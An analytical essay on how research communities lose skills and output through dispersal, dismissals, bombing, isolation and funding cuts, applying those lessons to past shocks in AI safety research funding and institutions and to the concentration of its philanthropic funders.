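The first way to lose a skill is to stop using it. Measuring Q was still difficult after the first success, and a Glasgow physicist judged the grease by comparing it with what had worked in earlier runs. That kind of judgement probably fades without practice, though Collins did not follow a group that had stopped. Magnet orders kept the Budker Institute's engineers in practice through the 1990s, but physicists with no money for parts did not have that opportunity.

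A skill can also be lost when a team disperses, even if every member keeps working. Suppose one person in a laboratory prepares the thread, another sets the clamp, and a third knows how long to keep measuring before trusting a reading. If they take jobs in three cities, each still has their part of the skill, but none of them can make the measurement alone. Their new colleagues may not know what to ask them, and a person whose part seemed routine may never mention it.

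Even a team that stays together and keeps working eventually loses its skills if no students arrive. This takes longer and is harder to notice, because the measurements continue until the last members retire. The students also have to stay, unlike those in the Russian laboratories whose graduate students planned to leave once they had their degrees.

These losses can happen at very different speeds. An institute that pays its staff but buys no materials loses practice first, while one that keeps a small working group but cannot recruit may have a decade or more to find students. Maintaining a unique collection, such as Eliava's phages, required someone to keep practising.

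### Moving a group or moving individuals

In the sapphire case, Checkhov carried the technique to Glasgow in two visits, and a single Glasgow physicist then took it to Stanford, but the receiving groups already had the apparatus and years of related experience. Collins found that only four of the twelve links through which laboratories learned to build the laser involved people moving for long periods. For a narrow technique and a well-prepared host, a visit may work as well as a permanent move.

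The more skills a technology requires, the harder it probably is for individuals to carry them. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that several British scientists had worked on the wartime American bomb, yet Britain took longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also had less money and had to build much of the industry from scratch, so missing colleagues can explain only part of the delay.

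The best figures come from finance, where *Can They Take It With Them?* followed star security analysts who changed employers. Their performance fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years, and those who moved alone had one of the steepest declines. Analysts who took teammates with them had no significant decline. That fits the idea that part of a person's skill depends on colleagues, but analysts who can persuade a new employer to hire their team may have been in a stronger position to begin with. Analysts who joined firms with better capabilities had no significant decline either, so a good employer can make up for a missing team.

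Philosophers disagree about what a group has that its members lack. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence for collective knowledge shows only that people interact. If so, a group's skill consists of its members' habits and how they have learned to work together, and moving the right five people should preserve it without the institute's name or building. But few hosts will take five people at once, and the emigrants of the 1990s mostly had to find posts one by one.

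### Can people write it down or rediscover it?

People do rediscover techniques, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these losses are permanent. An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had independently matched the Russian sapphire results, using tungsten wire. A British and a French laboratory each built a more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians. Techniques also become routine. Two Canadian firms were soon making the TEA laser for sale, so a laboratory could buy one without learning to build it.

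Rediscovery takes time, which a small field may not have. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, and Stalin gave the project top priority. Copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed, partly because the Soviets first had to produce the plutonium. People also need to believe that a result is possible before they will work to rediscover it. A physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser took so much patience to start that nobody would keep trying without knowing that it could work. Good publications can give readers that confidence even when they leave out the method, as long as readers trust them.

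Better recording could help too. Nature's editorial points to the Journal of Visualized Experiments, which has scientists film their techniques. Film would have shown the short thread, and perhaps the hand going behind the ear if the camera operator had thought that worth filming. The Glasgow group recorded in its notebook whose grease was on the thread because it had learned by then that this mattered.

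AI may be able to find patterns that experts overlook. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave a language model examples of how expert and novice tutors had answered children's mistakes in mathematics, and asked it to write out the steps the experts followed. About 450 people who had never tutored mathematics then wrote replies to other mistakes, most of them with guidance. The model's guidance narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than guidance from interviews with expert tutors did. This is good evidence that records can contain more than the people who made them could explain. The method may work less well on laboratory notebooks, because they leave out most of what researchers did by hand, whereas a tutor's written reply is a complete record of the task.

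*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a less encouraging trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through a set of biology procedures without a teacher. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Only 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it finished the core procedures, though those with AI got somewhat further on most steps. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which supports the case for film. Newer models might help more. The trial had no group with a human teacher, so it can't show how much personal contact would have added.

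### How common such losses are

Collins studied a handful of laboratories and chose new and difficult techniques. His studies show that a lack of tacit knowledge can delay capable scientists for years, but they don't show how many techniques are like that. A standard chemical analysis that thousands of people perform would survive the closure of any one institute.

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger project, which set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The written methods were not complete enough to design a full protocol for any of the experiments, so the team had to ask the original scientists for details. Those scientists were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no help or no reply for 32%. The team eventually repeated 50 experiments.

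Most of the missing details were ordinary, such as catalogue numbers, cell density or the amount injected. Someone could have written them down, so they are closer to concealed knowledge than to the feel for grease. The team also wanted to follow the original methods closely, a stricter aim than getting a similar result another way. *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* describes the same difficulty in Brazil's biomedical research, where many steps go unrecorded and scientists rely on personal experience. Both projects show how much repeating a method depends on reaching the people who used it, but neither measures how often a skill has been lost.

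Lost skills are hard to count because sociologists can study a technique only if someone still practises it or wants it back. Their studies therefore cover too many difficult techniques, which makes know-how look more fragile than it is. They also cover too few complete losses, which has the opposite effect.

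## Other sudden losses: people, buildings, contact and funding

Russian laboratories lost money, staff and working equipment within the same few years, so we can't tell from their history which loss did the most harm. Elsewhere, these losses happened more separately. Nazi Germany drove out scientists while their laboratories stayed intact. Allied bombing wrecked laboratories a decade later, but most of the scientists survived. The First World War cut scientists off from foreign colleagues even in places the fighting never reached. In the United States, the government has sometimes cut funding for one narrow field but not for related ones.

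### Scientists and buildings in Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. More than 1,000 academics lost their posts. By 1940 German and Austrian universities had dismissed 15.0% of their physicists, 14.1% of their chemists and 18.7% of their mathematicians. The losses were very uneven. Heidelberg, for example, dismissed 60% of its mathematicians and none of its physicists.

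Bombing also affected institutes unevenly, but which ones burned depended mostly on luck. In 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their targets, so the Royal Air Force aimed at whole towns. Universities were never on the target lists.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the value of people and buildings. An earlier draft, Waldinger (2012), describes the method at length. He listed the scientists in 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, and counted their papers in leading journals. He compared departments that had lost people with those that had not, and bombed departments with unbombed ones. The data on bomb damage came from university archives, because institutes had reported the damage in detail when they asked for money to rebuild.

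Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely departments differed. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations. If output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after the loss of scientists and to the 48th after the loss of buildings. The average department had ten scientists, so a 10% loss of scientists is roughly the effect of dismissing one person.

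The two groups of departments differed more in the long run. Bombed departments had caught up by 1961 and were slightly ahead by 1970, perhaps because their new facilities were better, though this lead is not statistically reliable in every version of the analysis. Departments that had dismissed people were still behind in 1980, almost 50 years later. Waldinger estimates that because of the dismissals, the affected departments published 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980, a loss of about a third of their output. The dismissed scientists' own papers came to only 1,181. Bombing reduced output by 1,028 papers, or 5.7%.

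The comparison between the dismissals and the bombing is more reliable for the long run than for the first years. Waldinger's first measurement after the bombing is for 1950 and covers papers from several years around that date, so it probably misses the worst months after the war. Even in 1950, a gap between the two effects as large as the one he found would appear by chance about one time in ten. The bombed departments had also been gaining on the others during the 1930s, and if they would have kept gaining without the bombing, it harmed them more than the estimate implies. The lasting effect of the dismissals, however, held up when Waldinger left out East German and Austrian universities, and when he allowed for the postwar occupation zones and the damage to each city.

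Most universities had finished rebuilding by the end of the 1950s, and Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover required up to 1,000 hours of building work from each student. The evidence therefore concerns damage followed by reconstruction, whereas Russian institutes in the 1990s had ageing equipment and nobody to pay to replace it.

In *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (2012), Waldinger also notes that science now depends far more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, and that it is not entirely clear how far his results can guide current policy. A third of the departments he studied were in mathematics, which needs little more than a library. A chemistry institute bombed in 1944 was also much cheaper to replace than a modern accelerator laboratory would be.

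### Why the loss of people lasted

Part of the answer is that the dismissed scientists were unusually good. The dismissed physicists made up 15% of the profession but had received 64% of the citations to papers published before 1933. Losing one scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, several times as much as losing an average one.

But many departments hired again. The number of scientists at German universities grew enormously after the war, and Waldinger found that smaller departments explain only some of the decline. The main cause was that the new appointments were worse than the old ones, especially where a department had lost its best people. In an interview for Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, he suggested that either the remaining professors could no longer recognise good candidates or good candidates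 no longer wanted to come.

Waldinger's other studies of the dismissals seem to disagree. In *Peer effects in science* (2012), he followed the scientists who kept their posts, up to 1938, and found no sign that losing colleagues in the same department reduced their output, even when the colleagues were very eminent. In *Quality matters* (2010), he found that doctoral students in mathematics suffered badly. When the quality of a department's professors rose by one standard deviation, its students became 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertations in a leading journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. The dismissals hurt students' prospects in departments where they suddenly lowered that quality, but hardly changed it in others.

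The three results are consistent because they measure different people's work. Established mathematicians already had problems and methods, so they could carry on after their colleagues were dismissed. Students still needed both, and lost the professors who would have supplied them. A department's total output also includes papers by the students and new appointees who joined it later, and the dismissals had made both groups weaker. A department could therefore decline for decades even though the professors who stayed in 1933 published no less than before.

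Losing a close collaborator may have been an exception. An early draft of the study of colleagues estimated that losing an average co-author cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. This fits the evidence on star analysts, whose performance fell less when they moved with their teammates.

Senior members' output is therefore a poor warning sign for a community under strain. The Landau Institute's remaining theorists could publish well throughout the 1990s, and the effect of the departures would appear only in the next generation of researchers.

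### Contact with colleagues abroad

Before 1914, European and American scientists read one another's journals within weeks of publication and met at hundreds of international congresses. The First World War ended most of this. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the change partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue when it arrived. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still 100 days in the early 1920s. The number of large international congresses fell from 443 between 1900 and 1914 to seven between 1915 and 1918.

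Scientific contact remained limited after the First World War because Allied scientists organised a boycott to punish their German and Austrian colleagues for supporting the war. The boycott kept those colleagues out of every international conference in 1919 and still kept them out of about half in 1925. It formally ended in June 1926.

Iaria and colleagues first examined whether scientists still knew of work on the other side. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Ignorance of the new work explains this better than hostility does, because citations to the enemy's prewar research did not drop, and hostile scientists would presumably have stopped citing that too.

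To test whether this harmed research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied heavily on foreign work with fields that had relied on it less. Before the war, Germany produced 32% of the most important research that American biochemists cited, but only 6% of what American biologists cited. Both groups lived in the same country through the same war, yet after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than the biologists' record would predict. Italian physicists, who had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone, published about 55% fewer papers compared with a field that had cited leading work only from its own country.

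Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out effects of the war other than delayed journals. They checked 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in greater numbers. Leaving out chemists, who did most of the work on poison gas, hardly changed the result. The effect also depended on the quality of the lost research. Scientists cut off from the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those cut off from the top 3%.

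Scientists who had relied on leading research from friendly countries also published less. Their decline was perhaps half as large as the main one, and the study's data can't clearly distinguish the two. If contact became difficult even between allies, some of the damage may have come from wartime disruption to travel and post rather than the boycott.

By 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but in 1930 the scientists who had depended on enemy research were still publishing less, relative to others, than in 1913. The study follows only people who held university posts by 1914, so it doesn't show whether younger scientists did better. For Serbian scientists under sanctions in the 1990s, isolation also outlasted the ban.

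Isolation does not always have this effect. Soviet mathematics was cut off for decades and remained strong, probably because it had enough good people to advance the field on their own. The American biochemists of 1914 had no such community at home. A small field that takes its best ideas from elsewhere has much more to lose from isolation than a large one that produces its own.

### Cuts to federal grants

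In 2004 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, cut its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were spending more. Such cuts are common enough in the United States to study. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) used the payroll records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. It identified federal programmes in narrow fields, such as cardiovascular disease research, whose total funding temporarily fell by 40% or more, and compared people who had been working in those fields with people whose fields had no such cut.

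A researcher in an affected field lost about 14% of their total funding. The loss was smaller than the cut because only some grants were due for renewal and because private money filled part of the gap. Private funding rose by 29% in the fields that received any. Publications fell by about 15%, and they fell more in basic research, in better journals and among papers with more citations. Researchers who had recently won a grant were barely affected.

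The private money roughly doubled researchers' chance of appearing as an inventor on a patent, but other inventors cited the extra patents less. Companies owned more of the patents, and the firm that had paid for the research owned over 40% of those company patents. Researchers also became much less likely to start a high-technology company. Federal grants usually come without any claim on the results, whereas Babina and colleagues found that companies' contracts with universities give the sponsor broad rights to them. A laboratory could keep its staff by taking corporate money, but less of what it learned then reached other scientists freely.

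These shocks were modest compared with those of 1992. A cardiologist whose programme shrank could apply to another one, keep a university salary and wait for the budget to recover. If the government cut every field at once, many of those alternatives would disappear, and more researchers would compete for the same company money. The estimates count only papers in PubMed, a biomedical database, so they provide little evidence about physics or engineering.

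The budget cuts were temporary, but the affected researchers' own funding stayed lower. A researcher who fails to win a renewal has fewer results to show in the next application, which makes another failure more likely. This effect does carry over to larger crises.

### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration's funding cuts were a broader shock to researchers. In early 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, ended 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The agency froze another 1,534 grants between February and August, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*. By mid-June the National Science Foundation had cut grants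 worth $1.5 billion, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Budget Cuts Are Robbing Early-Career Scientists of Their Future*.

In June 2025, a federal judge ruled against hundreds of the terminations, and the agencies reinstated some grants. Congress mostly refused the cuts proposed for 2026. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that the president has asked for deep cuts again for 2027, including 55% at the National Science Foundation, and that the uncertainty itself prevents researchers from committing to long projects.

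The damage so far is small when measured by the number of people funded. The number of scientists leading NIH grants fell 4.0%, from 52,137 in 2024 to 50,043 in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*. It was the first drop in a decade and followed growth of 26% since 2016. In Russia, research staff fell by 14% in the first year of the collapse alone.

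Oliveira and colleagues found that early-career scientists were hit hardest. For *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine soon after the cuts began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points below the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. The equivalent drop for staying in the United States was 21 points. Because respondents were recalling their earlier feelings during a crisis, some probably overestimated how confident they had been. People also often don't act on such intentions.

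Nobody has a national count of who has actually left, as Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts*, a story for the Associated Press. The partial measures point the same way:

- American physics doctorates who graduated in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years.
- Major research universities accepted 15% fewer applicants to doctoral programmes for autumn 2026 than a year earlier.
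- More than half of the states have lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, according to a coalition of businesses that campaigns for research funding.

The fall in admissions may matter most. The chemist Omar Yaghi, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025, made news when he left Berkeley to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but there is no record of what the field lost when a student was never admitted. If the German results apply, the effect of smaller cohorts will take a decade or more to appear, while established scientists keep publishing.

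Short interruptions can do lasting harm too. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* describes a survey of 941 scientists with terminated grants. The survey team warns that even a temporary stop-work order can undo years spent winning the trust of the communities that take part in a study. If a court restores the money, that trust may not return. The biologist Sean Eddy showed Michigan Public the bare desks where members of his Harvard laboratory used to work. At 60, he thinks the loss is "probably not recoverable". He would like a younger scientist to take over the space, but Harvard has frozen hiring.

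There is little evidence yet on research output, and the best study finds no clear effect of funding. *Science under Threat?* (2026) finds no statistically significant difference in papers since 2025 between American economists who had relied heavily on federal funding and those who had not. American output did fall relative to British output, but if anything it fell more among economists with little federal funding. The fall was concentrated in politically sensitive topics, although that pattern could just about be due to chance. Researchers may be avoiding subjects that could bring them trouble, whether or not they have a grant to lose.

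Economics is a weak test, though, because it needs no reagents and its papers often take years to appear.

Scientists have changed research topics under political pressure before. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) reports that American scientists exposed to international tensions lost federal funding relative to similar colleagues and, from about 2019, became more likely to switch topics. Many switched before they had won any new grant, so new funding alone does not explain the change. A count of active researchers would still include these scientists even though they had left their original field.

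### Ukraine since 2022

Ukrainian scientists have faced several of these losses at once since Russia's full-scale invasion. *The effects of war on Ukrainian research* (de Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach, 2023) reports a survey of about 2,500 of them in the autumn of 2022. Nearly a fifth had left the country, and the most active researchers were the most likely to leave. About 15% of those who stayed had given up research, and many of the others had much less time for it.

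The survey separates the loss of people from the loss of access. Almost a quarter of the scientists still in Ukraine had lost something essential to their research, and about a fifth could not physically reach their institutions. Foreign universities can make up for some of this by offering library access, computing time and remote posts, which costs less than repairing a building. Ukraine has barred most men of military age from going abroad, so for many scientists this is the only kind of help available.

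Many of the emigrants held short, insecure contracts. Some may return when the war ends, as physicists did to Belgrade, but those whose contracts run out before then may leave science. The survey dates from the first year of the war and reached only people able to answer it, so it may understate the damage at that time and doesn't cover any damage since.

### Which loss does most harm

The German, First World War and American studies all counted papers, so their results can go side by side, with some caution.

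| Loss | Comparison | Fall in papers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | German departments with and without dismissals | 33.5% over 1933–80 | None by 1980 |
| Buildings | German departments with and without bomb damage | 5.7% over 1944–80 | By 1961 |
| Contact | American biochemists and biologists after 1914 | About 33% | None by 1930 |
| Money | American researchers with and without a large cut to their field | About 15% | Their funding stayed lower |

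The losses can't be ranked exactly from these rows because the shocks differed in size. The American researchers lost 14% of their funding and about 15% of their papers, a roughly proportionate loss. The German universities dismissed about 15% of their scientists, and the affected departments lost a third of their papers, far more than a proportionate loss even allowing for departments that lost a larger share of their scientists. The biochemists' one-third loss resulted from a nearly complete break with their main foreign source.

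Still, the studies agree that the best work suffered most, whether they measured the departure of star scientists, the loss of access to the top 1% of papers or the disappearance of highly cited publications. They also agree that the losses lasted longer than the events that caused them, except when the loss was of buildings.

The studies conflict over what established scientists need. Those who stayed in Germany after 1933 did not measurably suffer from losing colleagues in their own departments, but those cut off from foreign research after 1914 did. One explanation is that the best ideas in a specialised field usually come from elsewhere, so scientists depend more on foreign journals than on colleagues in their own departments. The studies also cover different periods. The one on German colleagues stops in 1938, only five years after most of the dismissals, while the one on lost contact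 covers sixteen years.

Findings on emigration also conflict. After German Jewish chemists reached the United States, patents in their fields rose by 31%, mainly because the newcomers attracted other people to those fields, according to a study described in Clarivate's interview with Waldinger. The Soviet mathematicians who arrived in the 1990s brought no clear increase in American output. They found few new posts, whereas chemistry had industries that could grow to employ more people.

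The findings on funding are the hardest to reconcile. In Russia, Ganguli found that $500 more than doubled the output of scientists at the margin, while an American researcher who lost 14% of their funding, but still had a salary, published 15% less. Losing money for reagents reduces a scientist's output, but when the money pays for food, the field loses the scientist. A small funding shock therefore reduces output, as in the one Babina and colleagues measured, while a large one leads to a loss of people like the one from which the German departments had not recovered after half a century.

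## AI safety research: shocks so far and present dependencies

Between 2022 and 2025, AI safety research lost a large donor, a well-known university institute, one company's main alignment team and much of its support in the US government. But it has never lost most of its money at once, as Russian science did in 1992. The field was growing throughout this period, so people who lost a job in it could usually find another. These cases are therefore better evidence of how the field copes when one part fails than of what would happen if several failed together.

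### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and used money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. By the middle of that year it had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Of these, 76 were for AI and totaled $20 million. Many of the fund's grants were small payments to newcomers. More than 30 helped people train or change careers, and over 20 paid students between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer projects, mostly on AI safety. The fund also gave more than 100 people budgets to make grants from, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

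The FTX Future Fund lasted less than nine months. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported the team's resignation the same day. Those who signed the resignation statement, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, could only offer to try to answer grantees' questions in their personal capacities. According to ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants without waiting to be ordered to.

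The fund's quick growth probably made its collapse worse. It had drawn in people with little experience to show other funders, and they now had to compete with established groups for less money. The Russian scientists of 1992 were badly paid, but they had at least kept their posts.

Open Philanthropy, which was and still is the field's largest funder, invited applications from grantees whose money had never arrived and from those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. Applicants could submit what they had already written for the Future Fund, so the form was quick to fill in. Open Philanthropy, which has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, gets its money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

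Unlike Soros's $500 grants, these went only to people whose work Open Philanthropy judged good enough. It promised to consider the value of continuity, but it expected its standard to rise and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. Open Philanthropy later listed $753,162 for individuals who had been planning career changes with Future Fund money. It recorded grants to organisations separately, so the rescue cost more than that. Nobody has compared the people it funded with those it turned down, so it is unclear how many people the grants kept in the field.

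### The recovery claims

Under US bankruptcy law, the people winding up a failed company can demand back some of the payments it made before it failed, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The FTX estate drew up a list of over 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. By the spring of 2024 it had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a summary of an independent examiner's findings. The estate's lawyers decided that the smallest donations weren't worth chasing, but many people with grants under $50,000 had received demand letters anyway.

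Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that two linked charities had repaid all $26.8 million they received from FTX in 2022. The charities housed several projects of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and has long funded AI safety. They then decided to turn these projects into separate legal entities, because FTX's collapse had shown the drawbacks of keeping them together. BERI, a Berkeley non-profit that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX's estate wanted records of at least $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

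The deadline for claims to recover FTX grants passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A grantee in New Zealand pointed out that the limit there was six years. Russian institutes lost their income in 1992, but nobody asked them to repay money they had already spent.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears, is an example of how one funder's collapse can combine with other troubles. Its three main funders were the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money. Habryka, who heads Lightcone, writes that it had spent or committed its FTX money before the fraud came to light and had run out of cash by early 2023. Lawyers advised Lightcone not to answer the FTX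 estate until the legal position was clearer, and the estate sued. Open Philanthropy declined to pay towards a settlement.

Lightcone returned about half of its FTX money and spent another 15% of it on legal fees, according to its fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Tallinn and an associated fund provided $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance, and would withhold half of any future grants to Lightcone until they had recovered $1.29 million.

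Meanwhile, Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, had stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. In its fundraising appeal, Lightcone attributed this to concern for Moskovitz's reputation and said Open Philanthropy's staff still rated its work highly. About half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers also had to recuse themselves from decisions on Lightcone, many because they were friends with its staff. Lightcone's annual spending had fallen from $8 million to $3 million, and it had about $200,000 in the bank, enough for less than a month without new income.

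This is one organisation's account, written to raise money, and Lightcone had also taken on a costly conference site. It still shows that funders who look separate can become unavailable at the same time. Here, one had collapsed, another had become worried about its reputation, and the third was too close to the applicant.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed with money it had been unable to spend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and its researchers were among the first academics to work on AI safety. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Open Philanthropy had granted it £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Much of the grant remained unspent because the faculty could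 process few new appointments and, from 2020, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising.

The Future of Humanity Institute declined over four years. Junior researchers on fixed contracts left and the institute could not replace them, so by June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 headcount. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement blamed "administrative headwinds". *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that every former employee Ough spoke to believed the university meant to throttle their work.

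The university had complaints too. Staff ignored rules on travel and email, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, wrote on resigning in 2021 that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him for months before accepting that his apology was sincere. The university told him that the closure had nothing to do with the email. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, was still open in late 2024, so the faculty's rules alone can't explain the closure.

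Nobody stepped in to save the institute itself. Its senior staff considered hiring a chief executive, joining a college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford altogether, though they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. None of the plans worked out. The institute's largest team, the AI governance group, had already left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation that continued after the institute closed.

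Most of the people Ough traced stayed close to the institute's subjects. Toby Ord kept working on AI governance elsewhere in Oxford, Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that aims to build safe AI, and Sandberg joined a new research centre. Others had moved earlier to AI companies, government agencies and think tanks. The community survived its institute much as the Landau school did, but more easily, because there were jobs in the same field nearby. However, the people named here are well known, and the trainees whom the institute could no longer hire after 2020 are harder to trace.

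### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, led the team. In May 2024 both resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI broke up the team.

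Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People who knew the team's work told Fortune that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and never delivered the promised fifth of computing power. Leike and these sources were criticising a former employer or colleagues, and OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work through the company. But the team's research plan depended on the promised resources, and nobody outside the company could enforce the promise.

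Part of the team's work continued at a rival company, Anthropic, which Leike joined within two weeks to lead research on similar problems. John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment work, joined Anthropic in August. Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Most other members moved to different teams at OpenAI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's career included three of the four cases. He interned at the Future of Humanity Institute, signed the Future Fund's resignation statement, and then joined the superalignment team. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, saying that he had leaked information, which he disputed. He then started an investment fund. An emergency grant would hardly have changed his mind when he had that option.

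### The US government's AI safety institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the government's standards agency. By August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on assessing foreign AI systems.

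The American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name and some of the purposes behind that word, but it survived and went on testing models. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described continuing joint work with it. No American body took over its wider mission, although Britain's equivalent, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, had a larger budget and kept working with the same companies. It is hard to tell how many specialists the American institute lost. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in 2026 that the institutes in both countries had struggled to keep staff.

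The nearest comparable event of 2026 was a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Early that year, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. No safety team closed because of the dispute, and Anthropic's income kept growing. But the dispute showed that a government can threaten the income of a company that employs many of the field's researchers, for reasons unrelated to their research.

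### How concentrated the money is

Philanthropic funding grew quickly after the FTX collapse, but most of it still comes from one source. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars, taken from funders' grant lists and announcements, or estimated where funders published no figure.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
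| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no figure |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no figure |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if a single funder provides everything, and close to 0 if there are many small ones. Coefficient's share in 2025 was 400 ÷ 554, or 72%. Longview's was 11%, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 6% and Macroscopic's 5%. The sum is

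0.72² + 0.11² + 0.06² + 0.05² + smaller terms ≈ 0.54

Coefficient alone accounts for 0.52 of the 2025 index. In the 2026 forecasts, its share of funding falls to 56% and the index to about 0.38. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. Soviet science in the late 1980s, which got about 97% of its money from the state budget, scores at least 0.94 on the same index. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 0.18.

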